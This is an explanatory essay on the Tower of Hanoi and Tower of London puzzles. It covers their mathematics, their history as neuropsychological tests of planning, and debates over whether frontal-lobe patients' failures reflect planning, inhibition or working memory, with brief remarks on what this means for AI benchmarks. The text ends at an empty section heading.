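# Tower of Hanoi and Tower of London: what tests of human planning teach about AI planning failures

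## What are the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London, and what would planning on them be?

The Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London are puzzles in which a solver moves disks or beads between three pegs, one at a time, until they match a required arrangement. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas released the Tower of Hanoi as a game in 1883. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published the Tower of London in 1982 as a test for patients with brain damage. Neuropsychologists use both puzzles to measure how well people plan, and in 2025 the Tower of Hanoi also became a test of reasoning in AI systems.

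Part of the appeal of these tests is that so much of the process is visible. The mathematician Andreas Hinz, whom Freiberger (2012) interviewed for *The Tower of Hanoi*, said that "you can watch people think". However, an experimenter watches people move disks and has to infer their thinking, and much of the trouble with these tests comes from that inference.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and several disks, all of different sizes. The disks start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

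Call the starting peg A, the spare peg B and the goal peg C. With three disks the shortest solution has seven moves:

1. small disk from A to C
2. medium disk from A to B
3. small disk from C to B
4. large disk from A to C
5. small disk from B to A
6. medium disk from B to C
7. small disk from A to C

The first move looks wrong because it puts the small disk on peg C, where the large disk must end up at the bottom. Move 5 looks odd because it returns the small disk to the peg where it started. Both are conflict moves, which are necessary moves that seem to lead away from the goal or that temporarily block the goal position. A solver who first moves the small disk to peg B can still finish, but needs at least eight moves.

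Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016) offered a reason why people find these conflict moves hard in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*. They built a computer model that solves the puzzle through intermediate targets. To simulate the human failures, they had the model pick those targets by how closely they resembled the goal.

The minimum number of moves follows from one observation. The largest disk can go from A to C only when C is empty and nothing lies on top of it, so all the other disks must be on B. Write *m*ₙ for the minimum with *n* disks. Shifting the smaller disks to B takes *m*ₙ₋₁ moves, the largest disk takes one, and bringing the smaller disks over to C takes *m*ₙ₋₁ again:

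*m*ₙ = 2*m*ₙ₋₁ + 1, with *m*₀ = 0.

Adding 1 to both sides gives *m*ₙ + 1 = 2(*m*ₙ₋₁ + 1). So *m*ₙ + 1 starts at 1 with zero disks and doubles with every disk added, which makes *m*ₙ = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million. Exactly one solution has that length, as *Fibonacci-like sequences for variants of the tower of Hanoi* (2022) notes.

Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of disks within a peg, so *n* disks have 3ⁿ legal positions, which is 27 for three disks and 59,049 for ten. Psychologists call the map of positions and legal moves the problem space. The three-disk map has 39 moves joining its positions, and an experimenter can draw a person's attempt on it as a path.

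### The Tower of London

The Tower of London has three beads of the same size in different colours, and three pegs of different heights that hold three, two and one bead. The solver must turn a start arrangement into a goal arrangement by moving one bead at a time, always from the top of a peg. Any bead may rest on any other, as long as the peg has room.

The beads can stand in six patterns, such as all three on the tall peg or one on each peg, and the colours can fill each pattern in six orders. That gives 36 positions, which Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2025) set out in *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*. Any position can be the start and any can be the goal, so there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 problems. The longest need eight moves, according to *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test* (Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville,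 2009).

A short problem shows the conflict move in the Tower of London. Blue is alone on the tall peg, the middle peg holds green with red on top, and the short peg is empty. In the goal, blue is where it was, red is alone on the middle peg, and green is on the short peg. The best solution takes three moves: red goes on top of blue, green goes to the short peg, and red returns to the middle peg. Red starts on the peg where it has to finish, but it must leave so that green can move. Moving red to the short peg first looks just as sensible, but it takes green's place, and the solution then takes four moves.

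In another problem, all three beads start on the tall peg, with red on top, then green, then blue. The goal is to have red on the short peg and green on the middle peg, with blue on top of green. This also takes three moves, but every move puts a bead in its final position. A solver who only checks whether some bead can move straight to its final position will solve it.

Unterrainer, Ruh and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Steps Forward in Development*, gave 45 children aged about four or five two kinds of three-move problem, direct ones and ones that needed a bead put aside, and tested them again a year later. At the first test, the younger group solved about 75 per cent of the direct problems in the minimum number of moves, but fewer than half of the others. Both kinds had the same rules and number of moves, so the children evidently understood the task and could cope with three moves.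 I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages, since the comparison used only two problems of each kind per child. A child may also fail the harder kind despite seeing that a bead has to be put aside, by making the tempting move anyway.

### Why problems of the same length differ

Testers have often measured a problem's difficulty by its minimum number of moves. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, report the standing criticism that this count captures too little of what a solver has to work out. Köstering, McKinlay and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Patterns of Planning Impairments in Parkinson's Disease*, distinguish two further properties. Search depth is the number of intermediate moves that a solver must consider before the first bead can go to its final place. Goal hierarchy is how clearly the order of the last moves can be seen from the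 goal. If the goal is a single stack, the bottom bead obviously has to arrive first, but a goal with one bead on each peg doesn't show the order.

Köstering and colleagues analysed data from 60 adults, half of them with Parkinson's disease, on problems that all needed five moves. Their statistical model split the sample into two groups. When problems required two initial intermediate moves instead of one, success fell by about a fifth for 73 per cent of people and to roughly zero for the other 27 per cent. These figures are rough because each person had only two problems of each type, but counting moves alone would miss a difference of that size.

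Problems also differ in how many shortest solutions they have. Fimbel and colleagues found between one and eight per problem. When there are several, a solver who chooses carelessly is more likely to stay on one of them.

Andrews and colleagues prefer to measure a problem's difficulty by how many things a solver must relate to one another at the hardest single step. In one of their four-disk problems, yellow sits on white on the left pole and blue sits on black on the right. The goal leaves yellow and blue on the poles where they began and puts white and black on the middle pole. The solver therefore has to move yellow and blue off their poles and later return them. On this view, adding easy steps makes a problem longer but not harder in the same sense.

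### Planning, look-ahead and execution

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions before acting, by working out where they lead. Look-ahead is working out the results of future moves before making the next one. Execution is carrying out a sequence that the solver has already chosen or been given. A person who copies the seven Hanoi moves from the list above executes a perfect solution without planning.

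Looking ahead can take a lot of computation even on a small puzzle. Fimbel and colleagues calculated how many steps a search program needs to find a shortest Tower of London solution if it can store only the path it is building. The average was about 31 steps for a three-move problem, 311 for five moves and 10,000 for eight. The puzzle has only 36 positions, but the program examines the same ones repeatedly as it reaches them along different paths. A program that can store everything it has examined needs about 90 steps for eight moves.

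A solver moving a whole tower in the Tower of Hanoi can avoid nearly all of this work by following a simple rule. The solver moves the smallest disk, then makes the only legal move that does not involve it, and repeats these two steps. The smallest disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction: A, C, B, A if the number of disks is odd, and A, B, C, A if it is even. The rule produces the shortest solution for any number of disks, including the conflict moves, and the solver never has to think beyond the present move. A ten-disk tower is then long and tedious but requires no more look-ahead than a three-disk one. Hinz told Freiberger that extra disks add little difficulty once a person has the method, whereas irregular start and goal arrangements make the puzzle "pretty hard". Psychologists use such arrangements in their tests.

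Fimbel and colleagues point out that a program with a look-up table of all the answers could solve the Tower of London without any search. A solver who moves at random will also reach the goal eventually. Counting only minimum-move solutions as correct removes most of the random successes, but it still gives full marks to a remembered answer. In the red, green and blue example above, random legal moves produce the three-move solution one time in 36.

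Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, says a solver can explore a problem space by imagining a sequence of moves and evaluating it, or by making the moves and looking at what happens. People can mix the two, so there are many degrees of planning between full planning and none. Brancaccio and colleagues compared a mathematical model in which the solver plans everything before the first move with one in which planning and moving alternate. The plan-first model was a better fit for people aged 14 and over, while the alternating model was a better fit for children aged four to eight.

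Testers commonly count the time before the first move as planning time and the rest as execution time, as *A novel index to measure pre-planning in the Tower of London task* (Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues, 2025) does. But if a solver works out moves along the way, the execution time includes a lot of planning, and the recorded times don't show how much.

### What a score is supposed to measure

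Psychologists count planning among the executive functions, the mental processes that control other processes. People need these functions in situations that routine does not cover. The most studied are inhibiting a habit, updating what one holds in memory and switching between tasks, according to *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, a 2025 meta-analysis.

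Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when the test is repeated, or across its items. Repeating a tower puzzle is a problem because a test of executive functions depends on the task being new to the person, which it is only the first time.

Construct validity is how far the evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of the ability the test is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare AI systems. Scores on a planning test with good construct validity should correlate much more with scores on other planning tests than with scores on tests of other abilities. Researchers have not settled what the Tower of London measures, and Brancaccio and colleagues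 list high-level control, lower-level procedural planning and the demands on working memory as competing explanations. AI researchers have been less cautious, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

Two kinds of AI system matter for the comparison with people. Both are built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. One kind, the reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. If it receives a tower puzzle in words and must reply with a complete list of moves, it has to keep track of every position itself because it has no pegs to look at.

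An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and sees the results of its actions. An agent with a working copy of the puzzle can try a move, inspect the new position and take the move back, much as a person with real beads can. Every move in both puzzles is reversible, so experimenting only adds moves. In other tasks, an agent that experiments can fail the whole task by taking an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an e-mail.

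## Why did neuropsychologists use tower puzzles to test planning?

Neuropsychologists learn what parts of the brain do largely by studying people with brain damage. The effects of damage to the frontal lobes, the region behind the forehead, puzzled them for a long time. Some patients with this damage could still talk normally and carry out familiar tasks, but coped badly with new situations. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had described a loss of planning in such patients. Shallice wanted a theory that explained this pattern, and then a task to test it.

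### A theory of routine and non-routine action

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, began with the fact that people do most familiar things without deliberate attention. They proposed that memory holds a schema for each well-learned action, a stored routine that controls the action once triggered. One schema can activate others, as when the schema for driving a car activates those for steering, braking and overtaking.

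Several schemas are often active at once, and their actions may be incompatible. In the model, each schema has an activation value, which rises when a higher-level schema activates it and when the surroundings match its usual trigger. Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental process lower one another's values, so a small lead tends to grow. A schema takes control when its value passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this competition "contention scheduling". It requires no foresight and works well as long as the strongest habit is the right thing to do.

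When it isn't, a second level of control, the supervisory system, is needed. It monitors what the person is doing and raises or lowers the activation of particular schemas, but it can't select an action directly. Its influence ends when attention lapses. For example, one of the two authors had decided against another bite of a rich dessert but ate it after a moment's inattention.

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation that need supervision:

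- planning or making a decision
- correcting an action that has gone wrong
- doing something new or poorly learned
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or a temptation

Supervision is slow and has limited capacity, so people benefit from leaving routine actions to the lower level, though this occasionally leads to slips. One man went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening boots and jacket. In a slip called a capture error, a frequent routine replaces a similar but less frequent one. Anecdotes about slips fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Norman and Shallice designed it partly to explain them.

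Brain damage offered a better test of the model, because a patient whose supervisory system is disabled but whose schemas are intact should manage routine tasks and fail new ones. The model also predicts two kinds of failure. If one schema is much stronger than the others, the patient should be unable to stop it and will repeat the same response. The patient should be easily distracted when several schemas are about equally strong, because small changes in the surroundings then determine which one is triggered. Clinicians had observed both of these apparently opposite problems after frontal damage, and the model explains them by a single fault.

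The repetition shows up clearly in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, until the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. Patients with frontal damage tend to keep using the old rule even when the examiner tells them they are wrong.

The model is much vaguer about planning itself. Norman and Shallice say that people plan when no existing schema will achieve the goal, and that the supervisory system can start building new schemas out of old ones. The theory therefore gave Shallice a reason to test planning, but it doesn't explain how the supervisory system finds a sequence of moves that works.

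### Shallice's puzzle

Artificial intelligence research supplied some of what was missing. By the 1970s, several problem-solving programs used one part to plan or monitor actions and another to carry them out in detail. Norman and Shallice cite these programs as precedents for their supervisory system. One of them, computer scientist Gerald Sussman's HACKER, wrote plans for stacking toy blocks and repaired the plans that failed.

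A problem with three blocks became famous because such programs had trouble solving it. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that deals with one goal at a time may clear C off A and put A on B, but it then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to remove both to free A. The solver must consider the two goals together to find the right order. Tower of London problems with conflict moves require similar planning.

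In *Specific impairments of planning*, Shallice (1982) used ideas from this field to design a task that would depend heavily on planning. Anyone who can lift a bead and put it on a peg can make every move, but each problem requires a new order of moves, so a learned routine isn't enough. If the model is right, a patient with a damaged supervisory system should handle the beads normally but fail to solve the problems.

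Of the twelve problems in the original set, two needed at least two moves, two needed at least three, four needed at least four, and four needed at least five. Shallice gave them to patients with damage towards the front or back of the left or right half of the brain, and to people without brain damage. He mainly measured how many problems each person solved at the first attempt. The patients with damage at the left front had a specific deficit, and Shallice concluded from this and some additional tests that their planning was impaired.

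Shallice's article became very influential, with 3,207 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Later experiments did not confirm that the left side matters more than the right, but the broader claim about the frontal lobes lasted.

### Separating thinking from moving

A patient who takes a long time over a puzzle may be thinking slowly or moving slowly, and timing them with a stopwatch doesn't show which. Adrian Owen and four colleagues addressed this problem in their 1990 paper, *Planning and Spatial Working Memory Following Frontal Lobe Lesions in Man*. They tested 26 patients who had had surgery to remove tissue from one or both frontal lobes, and compared them with healthy people of similar age and intelligence.

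The patients worked on a touch screen that showed two sets of three coloured balls hanging in pockets. They had to rearrange the lower set to match the upper one by touching a ball and then the empty place where it should go. The computer ignored illegal moves and recorded the number of moves, the time before the first move and the time from then until the end.

Each patient also did a copying task. The computer moved the upper balls one at a time, and the patient copied each move with the lower balls. Experimenters call this control condition "yoked" because the computer replayed the moves that the same patient had made earlier when solving the problem. The patient only had to execute the moves, as a language model does if it follows a solution method that researchers supply.

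Subtracting the copying time from the solving time removes most of the movement time. If a patient waits nine seconds before touching the first ball when solving a problem, and three seconds when copying the same move, the estimated thinking time is six seconds. A patient with stiffer hands might take twelve seconds when solving and six when copying, which gives the same estimate. The experimenters applied the same subtraction to the period after the first move. Patients copied their own moves, so someone who had taken a roundabout route also had a longer route to copy.

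The correction mattered because the frontal patients moved more slowly than the healthy group. They also needed more moves and found fewer perfect solutions. After the experimenters allowed for movement, the patients' thinking time was normal before the first move but significantly longer afterwards.

Owen, Sahakian and colleagues (1995), in *Dopamine-Dependent Frontostriatal Planning Deficits in Early Parkinson's Disease*, interpret this as impulsiveness, with patients starting before they had a complete solution and needing extra time later to repair it. The numbers would also fit if patients thought for as long as healthy people but searched less efficiently and so started with a worse plan. The subtraction also assumes that people think and move at separate times. If a patient works out the next move while reaching for a ball, the estimate leaves out some of the thinking time.

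The 1990 experiment included two other spatial tests, because a tower puzzle also requires remembering positions. In the first, the patient watched a sequence of boxes light up and then touched them in the same order. The frontal patients had no significant difficulty, so they could evidently remember a short sequence and carry it out. This makes it less likely that they failed the puzzle because they forgot a finished plan.

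The second test required them to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without going back to boxes where they had already found one. The frontal patients did worse and made less use of an efficient strategy, which is to follow the same route round the boxes on each search. Patients who did badly on this test tended to do badly on the tower puzzle too.

### Parkinson's disease and a test without moves

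Patients with Parkinson's disease were a useful comparison for the researchers because the disease destroys cells that supply the chemical messenger dopamine to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures closely connected to the frontal lobes. But the disease also slows movement, so these patients' results on a test that depends on moving balls are hard to interpret.

Owen and colleagues therefore removed the moves altogether in their 1995 experiment. People looked at the two sets of balls, worked out the shortest solution in their heads and touched a number from one to five to say how many moves it needed. If they were wrong, they tried again. Each answer was a single touch, so harder problems required no more movement than easy ones, and nobody could start moving and work out the rest on the way.

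The experiment compared patients, 17 who had had frontal surgery and 56 who had Parkinson's disease, with healthy people of similar age and estimated verbal intelligence. Some of the Parkinson's patients were taking L-dopa, a drug that the body converts into dopamine.

| Group | Accuracy compared with healthy people | Time taken for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal surgery (17) | Worse on four- and five-move problems | No significant difference |
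| Mild Parkinson's, no medication (22) | Worse on three- and five-move problems | Slower on five-move problems |
| Mild Parkinson's, medicated (20) | No significant difference | Slower on four- and five-move problems |
| Severe Parkinson's, medicated (14) | Worse on four- and five-move problems | Slower on five-move problems |

The frontal patients made more errors but worked at normal speed, while the medicated patients with mild Parkinson's disease were accurate but slow. If speed and accuracy had been combined into a single score, the two groups could have looked equally impaired. The Parkinson's patients were slow only on the harder problems, so a general slowness in responding can't explain their delay.

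Owen and colleagues suggest that dopamine supports the accuracy of planning and that something else governs its speed. The evidence on medication is indirect because the experiment compared people taking the drug with other people who were not. Their case for impulsiveness in the frontal patients is also incomplete, because the times cover only problems answered correctly on the first try. Hasty answers would often be wrong and so would not be counted.

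The version of the puzzle also affected the results. In a 1992 study, unmedicated patients with mild Parkinson's disease planned normally when they could move the balls. In a later study, a similar group failed when they had to solve the problems entirely in their heads. This version was evidently harder, since healthy people thought for about twice as long on the four- and five-move problems as healthy people had in the 1992 study.

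### From frontal damage to planning

Tower puzzles appealed to neuropsychologists, who reasoned that the puzzles measure planning because patients with frontal damage fail them and the frontal lobes support planning. The first premise had good support. Owen had also tested patients with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and found no deficit on the Tower of London, so brain surgery in general does not explain the failures. The second premise had support beyond tower puzzles, since Norman and Shallice cite planning problems in frontal patients on mazes, construction tasks and complicated arithmetic.

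When frontal lobe damage lowers a patient's score on a tower puzzle, the damage has affected something the puzzle requires. That may not be planning, because the frontal lobes support other processes too. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman raised this problem in 1995 about frontal patients and the Tower of Hanoi.

The Stroop test shows how easily the inference goes wrong. A person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. Norman and Shallice report a 1974 study in which patients with frontal damage were the most impaired group on this test. By the same reasoning, the Stroop test would measure planning, although it doesn't require working out a sequence of actions. The usual explanation is that these patients have trouble suppressing the habit of reading the word.

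A similar weakness could lower a patient's score on the Tower of London. The puzzle is new to the solver, requires a plan and often includes a tempting wrong move, so it involves at least three of the five kinds of situation that Norman and Shallice listed. Like the young children whom Unterrainer and colleagues tested, a patient may not see that a bead has to be put aside, or may see this and make the tempting move anyway. Damage to the supervisory system could explain both failures, but only a patient who doesn't see the need to put the bead aside has failed to find the plan.

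Memory is another possible cause, and the 1995 experiment provides some evidence for it. Owen and colleagues asked people to touch four squares in as many different orders as they could. There are 24 possible orders, and everyone had 24 attempts. Frontal patients who produced fewer different orders were also less accurate on the tower problems. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect relation, compared with 0.36 in healthy people. Because there were only 17 frontal patients, the 0.79 figure is imprecise, and the data are compatible with values from about 0.5 to 0.9.

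Owen and colleagues conclude that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, contributes a great deal to performance on the tower task. The correlation could also arise because planning helps people on the memory test. Someone who goes through the orders systematically, first all those that begin with the top square and then all those that begin with the next, has much less to remember.

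## When a patient with frontal damage fails, is planning what failed?

A low score on a tower puzzle can have many causes, because the solver has to understand the rules, compare two arrangements, work out an order of moves, remember it and resist moves that only look right. Psychologists use the term task impurity when a test score depends on several abilities besides the one the tester wants to measure. Paul Burgess and Louise Phillips both wrote about it in 1997.

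A written arithmetic test also measures reading, but the examiner can avoid this by reading the questions aloud. Executive functions can't be isolated this way. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) explains that they control other processes and show only in how well those processes go. A test of inhibition, for example, needs a habit to inhibit. In the Stroop test that habit is reading, so someone who can barely read has almost nothing to suppress and may name the ink colours easily, even with poor inhibition.

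Impurity also makes it hard to compare one test with another. Scores on different executive tests usually correlate at 0.40 or less. This may be because the tests measure separate abilities, or because they measure the same ability with different materials, such as words in one test and positions in space in the other. *Examining Component Processes of Performance on the Tower of London* (Zook, 2005) repeats Burgess's observation that even small changes to a task can change how people behave on it.

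### When a goal conflicts with a subgoal

Goel and Grafman's 1995 experiment is the best-known attempt to explain frontal patients' failures by something other than planning. They gave the Tower of Hanoi to 20 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. The patients did worse than healthy people but seemed to use the same strategy of choosing moves that made the disks look more like the goal.

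This strategy needs little look-ahead. If the healthy people weren't looking far ahead either, better look-ahead can hardly explain why they did better than the patients. Goel and Grafman instead argued that the patients did worse because they failed to resolve conflicts between a goal and a subgoal.

The fifth move of the three-disk solution involves such a conflict. The large disk is already on the goal peg, C, and the small disk, on top of the medium disk on B, could move there immediately. But the medium disk has to reach C first, so the small disk must go to A. A solver who can't set the obvious goal aside will put the small disk on C and then have to move it off again.

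In 1997 Robin Morris and colleagues tested 21 patients with frontal damage, 38 with temporal lobe damage and 44 healthy people on problems with and without this kind of conflict. Comparing the two kinds of problem is a good way to deal with impurity, because both have the same rules, disks and hand movements. Patients with left frontal damage had difficulty with the conflict problems.

The wider evidence is mixed. In *A Meta-analysis on the neural basis of planning*, Nitschke, Köstering and colleagues collected ten Tower of London studies of brain-damaged patients, with 211 patients in all. Frontal patients were less accurate than healthy people in six studies, significantly so in four, but in one study of children they were significantly more accurate. Another study compared 13 frontal patients with 13 healthy men on five-move problems that were neutral, helpful or misleading. The patients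 used slightly fewer moves than the healthy men on the misleading problems, the opposite of what Goel and Grafman's explanation would suggest. The difference was well within what chance would produce, and with 13 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real deficit.

### A study of 137 students

Miyake and colleagues tried to address task impurity with statistics. They tested 137 students on nine fairly simple tasks, three for each of three executive functions, and then on several complex tests, including the Tower of Hanoi.

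| Function | The three tasks |
|---|---|
| Shifting between tasks | Alternately add 3 to and subtract 3 from a list of numbers; judge either the number or the letter in a pair, depending on its position; count the lines of either a large figure or the small figures that compose it |
| Updating memory | Remember the latest word in each of several categories; respond to every fourth tone of the same pitch; recall the last four letters of a list of unknown length |
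| Inhibition of habits | Name the ink colour of a colour word (Stroop); look away from a sudden cue to catch a brief arrow on the other side; withhold a practised response on hearing a tone |

Each inhibition task also uses a different skill besides inhibition. The Stroop test involves naming colours, the arrow task depends on eye movements, and the third task requires sorting words into animals and other things. A student who does well on all three probably doesn't owe it to colour naming or eye control. All three tasks require the student to stop a strong response.

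A latent variable is an estimate of what several test scores have in common. Nobody measures it directly. The analysis treats each score as a sum of three parts:

Stroop score = (weight × Inhibition) + whatever is particular to the Stroop test + chance

The equations for the other two inhibition tasks use the same Inhibition variable with different weights. A computer program finds the weights that best reproduce the correlations among all nine tasks. The analysis produced three latent variables that were related but distinct, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.63. A model with one general executive ability fitted the data significantly worse.

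The students then solved two four-disk Hanoi problems, each of which needed at least 15 moves. They averaged 46 moves in total, compared with a minimum of 30. The experimenters didn't suggest a strategy, because examiners who test patients usually don't. The experimenters expected most students to choose moves that seemed to bring them closer to the goal, and therefore thought Inhibition would matter.

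Inhibition predicted the Hanoi score, with a path coefficient of 0.37. A student one standard deviation higher on Inhibition tended to score 0.37 standard deviations better on the puzzle, or between four and five fewer moves across the two problems, given a standard deviation of 12 moves. Adding paths from Shifting and Updating didn't improve the model's fit.

Miyake and colleagues also looked at where each student first left the shortest solution. They counted two types of conflict move, and some moves belong to both.

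| Type of conflict move | Share of moves in the shortest solutions | Share of first errors |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a disk in the opposite direction from its final place | 26% | 55% |
| Blocks a goal peg | 33% | 68% |

Each type's share of first errors was about twice its share of the solution. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the Tower of Hanoi, as examiners typically give it, "should not be conceptualized as a 'planning' task", and thought the same might be true of the Tower of London. They added that a solver who used a more demanding strategy and had to track many subgoals would probably depend more on Updating and less on Inhibition.

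### How much the student study can support

The finding about inhibition is stronger than the conclusion about planning. Differences in Inhibition account for about 14 per cent of the variation in Hanoi scores (0.37 squared). Chance must explain part of the rest, since each score comes from only two problems. Planning might explain another part, but the study couldn't estimate how much because none of its latent variables represented planning. Miyake and colleagues had chosen three narrower functions, partly because researchers can define them more precisely.

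The conclusion also depends on how the students solved the puzzle, which the experimenters inferred from earlier research. The students were also healthy. Differences in inhibition could explain why one student does better than another even if patients fail because of damage to some other ability.

The first errors could also come from a failure to look ahead. A conflict move looks wrong until the solver sees what it makes possible, so someone who considers only the next move will get it wrong, however good their self-control. Most other moves look right even without looking ahead. Errors should therefore be concentrated on conflict moves whether people lack inhibition or look-ahead. The order of the moves matters too, because a student can make only one first error, and it is more likely to fall on a conflict move that comes early.

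There is some evidence that judging a conflict move involves look-ahead. In *Deconstructing the tower of London*, Carder, Handley and Perfect showed healthy people single moves in a five-disc version and asked whether each was correct. People took longer when there were more moves between the one shown and the one that finally put the disc in its place. They didn't have to hold back a move of their own, since someone else had already chosen the move. If the only difficulty were suppressing a tempting response, it is hard to see why the number of moves in between should matter. The most natural explanation is that people were following the moves forward in their heads.

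Zook tested the link with inhibition more directly. If conflict moves are hard because they require inhibition, scores on separate inhibition tests should predict success on problems with conflict moves better than success on other problems. Her second experiment did not find this difference.

Whether the puzzle tests planning also depends partly on how the goal is displayed. Examiners typically leave it in view, so a solver can keep glancing at it and choose one move at a time. Morgan (2013) reports an experiment with the four-disk Tower of Hanoi that made the goal harder to check. In the most demanding condition, people had to move the mouse and wait two and a half seconds to see it. They planned more in memory, needed fewer moves and gradually developed an efficient way of using subgoals.

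### Explanations based on memory

In 2001 Goel and Grafman, with David Pullara, proposed instead that frontal patients fail because the contents of their working memory fade too fast. They wrote a computer program that solved Hanoi problems by the same strategy of moving closer to the goal, and adjusted it until its results resembled those of 20 healthy people. When they made the contents of its working memory fade faster, it performed much like 20 patients with prefrontal damage, with particular trouble on the harder problems.

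The program shows that faster forgetting would be enough to produce the patients' scores, but the actual cause might be some other change that would produce them equally well. A model is more convincing if it matches several kinds of evidence at once. *A Computational Model of Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, a later dissertation, compares one model with the behaviour of healthy adults and frontal patients, and with brain scans of healthy adults.

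Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, give a more detailed account of how a solver might lose track of a goal. Earlier computer models often kept goals in a stack, a list that always returns the most recent unfinished goal and so never loses one. Altmann and Trafton removed the stack from an existing model of the mind and stored goals in ordinary memory, where each goal's activation fades gradually and fluctuates at random. The most active goal at any moment controls behaviour.

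In this model, old goals stay in memory after the solver has finished with them. Before acting on a new goal, the solver has to strengthen it until it is more active than all the old ones, which takes time. If the goal is strengthened too much, the solver may return to it later when it is no longer wanted. A goal that the solver sets aside also becomes less active than newer ones, so the solver can resume it only with a reminder that is present both when the goal is set aside and when it is time to resume it. Altmann and Trafton tested these ideas against the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi.

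Under the model, the tempting error in the three-disk example could have another cause. The solver may have worked out that the medium disk must go to C and that the small disk must therefore go to A. If that intention fades, the solver sees a small disk and a free place on its goal peg, and moves it to C. An observer would probably call this a failure of inhibition, although the solver found the right plan and may have good self-control.

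Kimberg and Farah (1993), in *A Unified Account of Cognitive Impairments Following Frontal Lobe Damage*, had already extended this argument beyond tower puzzles. Their computer model performed four tasks that frontal damage can impair, including the Stroop test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. When they weakened the links between items in its working memory, it made errors typical of frontal patients on all four tasks, without their having to damage a separate ability to inhibit responses.

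This affects how to read the student study, because the Stroop test is one of the three tasks behind its Inhibition variable. A person may succeed at the Stroop test by holding the instruction "name the ink" in mind, so that it outcompetes the habit of reading. Inhibition would then partly measure how well people hold on to a goal. Miyake and colleagues write about suppressing the stronger response, but they say in a footnote that their results fit equally well with the idea that people boost the weaker one.

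### Evidence on memory in healthy people

Zook describes a 2001 model by Marilyn Welsh and colleagues, who gave ten tests to a large sample of healthy young adults and used statistics similar to those of the student study. In that model, working memory explained more of the variation in planning than inhibition did. Welsh and colleagues treated planning as a latent variable, whereas Miyake and colleagues predicted the number of moves on two Hanoi problems, so the results differ but don't strictly contradict each other.

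Studies of single puzzles vary even more. In 1999 Welsh and two colleagues found that measures of working memory and inhibition together explained more than half of the variation in scores on a revised Tower of London, but only one inhibition measure was related to the Tower of Hanoi. Zook tested 85 students and found that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, contributed significantly to Tower of London scores, but working memory and inhibition did not. In her next experiment, measures of working memory and inhibition together explained 34 per cent of the variation.

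Experiments that interfere with memory avoid some of the problems with correlations. In 1999, Phillips and colleagues had healthy adults solve Tower of London problems while doing a second task. If both tasks need the same mental resource, people should do worse when they combine them. Second tasks that required control, such as producing a random sequence, did disrupt performance on the puzzle. But this doesn't clearly show that the puzzle relies on memory rather than inhibition, because people who try to say random numbers have to stop themselves from counting as well as keep track of which numbers they have used. Miyake and colleagues found that random number generation depends on both Inhibition and Updating.

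In her third experiment, Zook used a purer memory load by having people remember a set of letters while they solved Tower of London problems. When the letter task was harder, they were slower and less accurate on both tasks, so the puzzle seems to need some of the capacity that holds the letters. However, extra letters reduced accuracy no more on long problems than on short ones. If solvers store a whole plan before they start, longer plans should leave less room for letters. Perhaps they store only the next few moves, whatever the length of the problem.

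### Why the explanations disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the abilities overlap. In the student study, the correlation between Inhibition and Updating was about 0.63, with a plausible range from 0.30 to 0.96. Students who were good at one tended to be good at the other, so it's hard to tell which ability helped them with the puzzle. When the model included paths from all three functions, the path from Inhibition was 0.33 and the path from Updating was 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The simpler model with Inhibition alone is reasonable, but 137 students aren't enough to rule out a modest contribution from Updating.

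Researchers also use the same names for different things. Zook counted repeated errors on a card-sorting test as a sign of poor inhibition. Miyake and colleagues analysed the same kind of error on a similar test and found that it was related to Shifting, and that Inhibition explained almost nothing more. Two studies of "inhibition" and tower puzzles may therefore measure different abilities.

The puzzles differ too. Zook gave her students the same five-disk tower four times, so they could learn the repeating pattern that moves a whole tower of any size. The students in the earlier study had two different four-disk problems, one of which ended with the disks on more than one peg. The revised Tower of London has 30 problems of four to six moves. With puzzles this different, there is little reason to expect one list of abilities to explain performance on all of them equally well.

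The two explanations overlap. "Failed to inhibit a tempting move" describes what went wrong at a particular moment. The patient may have made the move because the goal had faded, because self-control was weak, or because they didn't see that the move was wrong. The number of moves is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

### How to find out which ability failed

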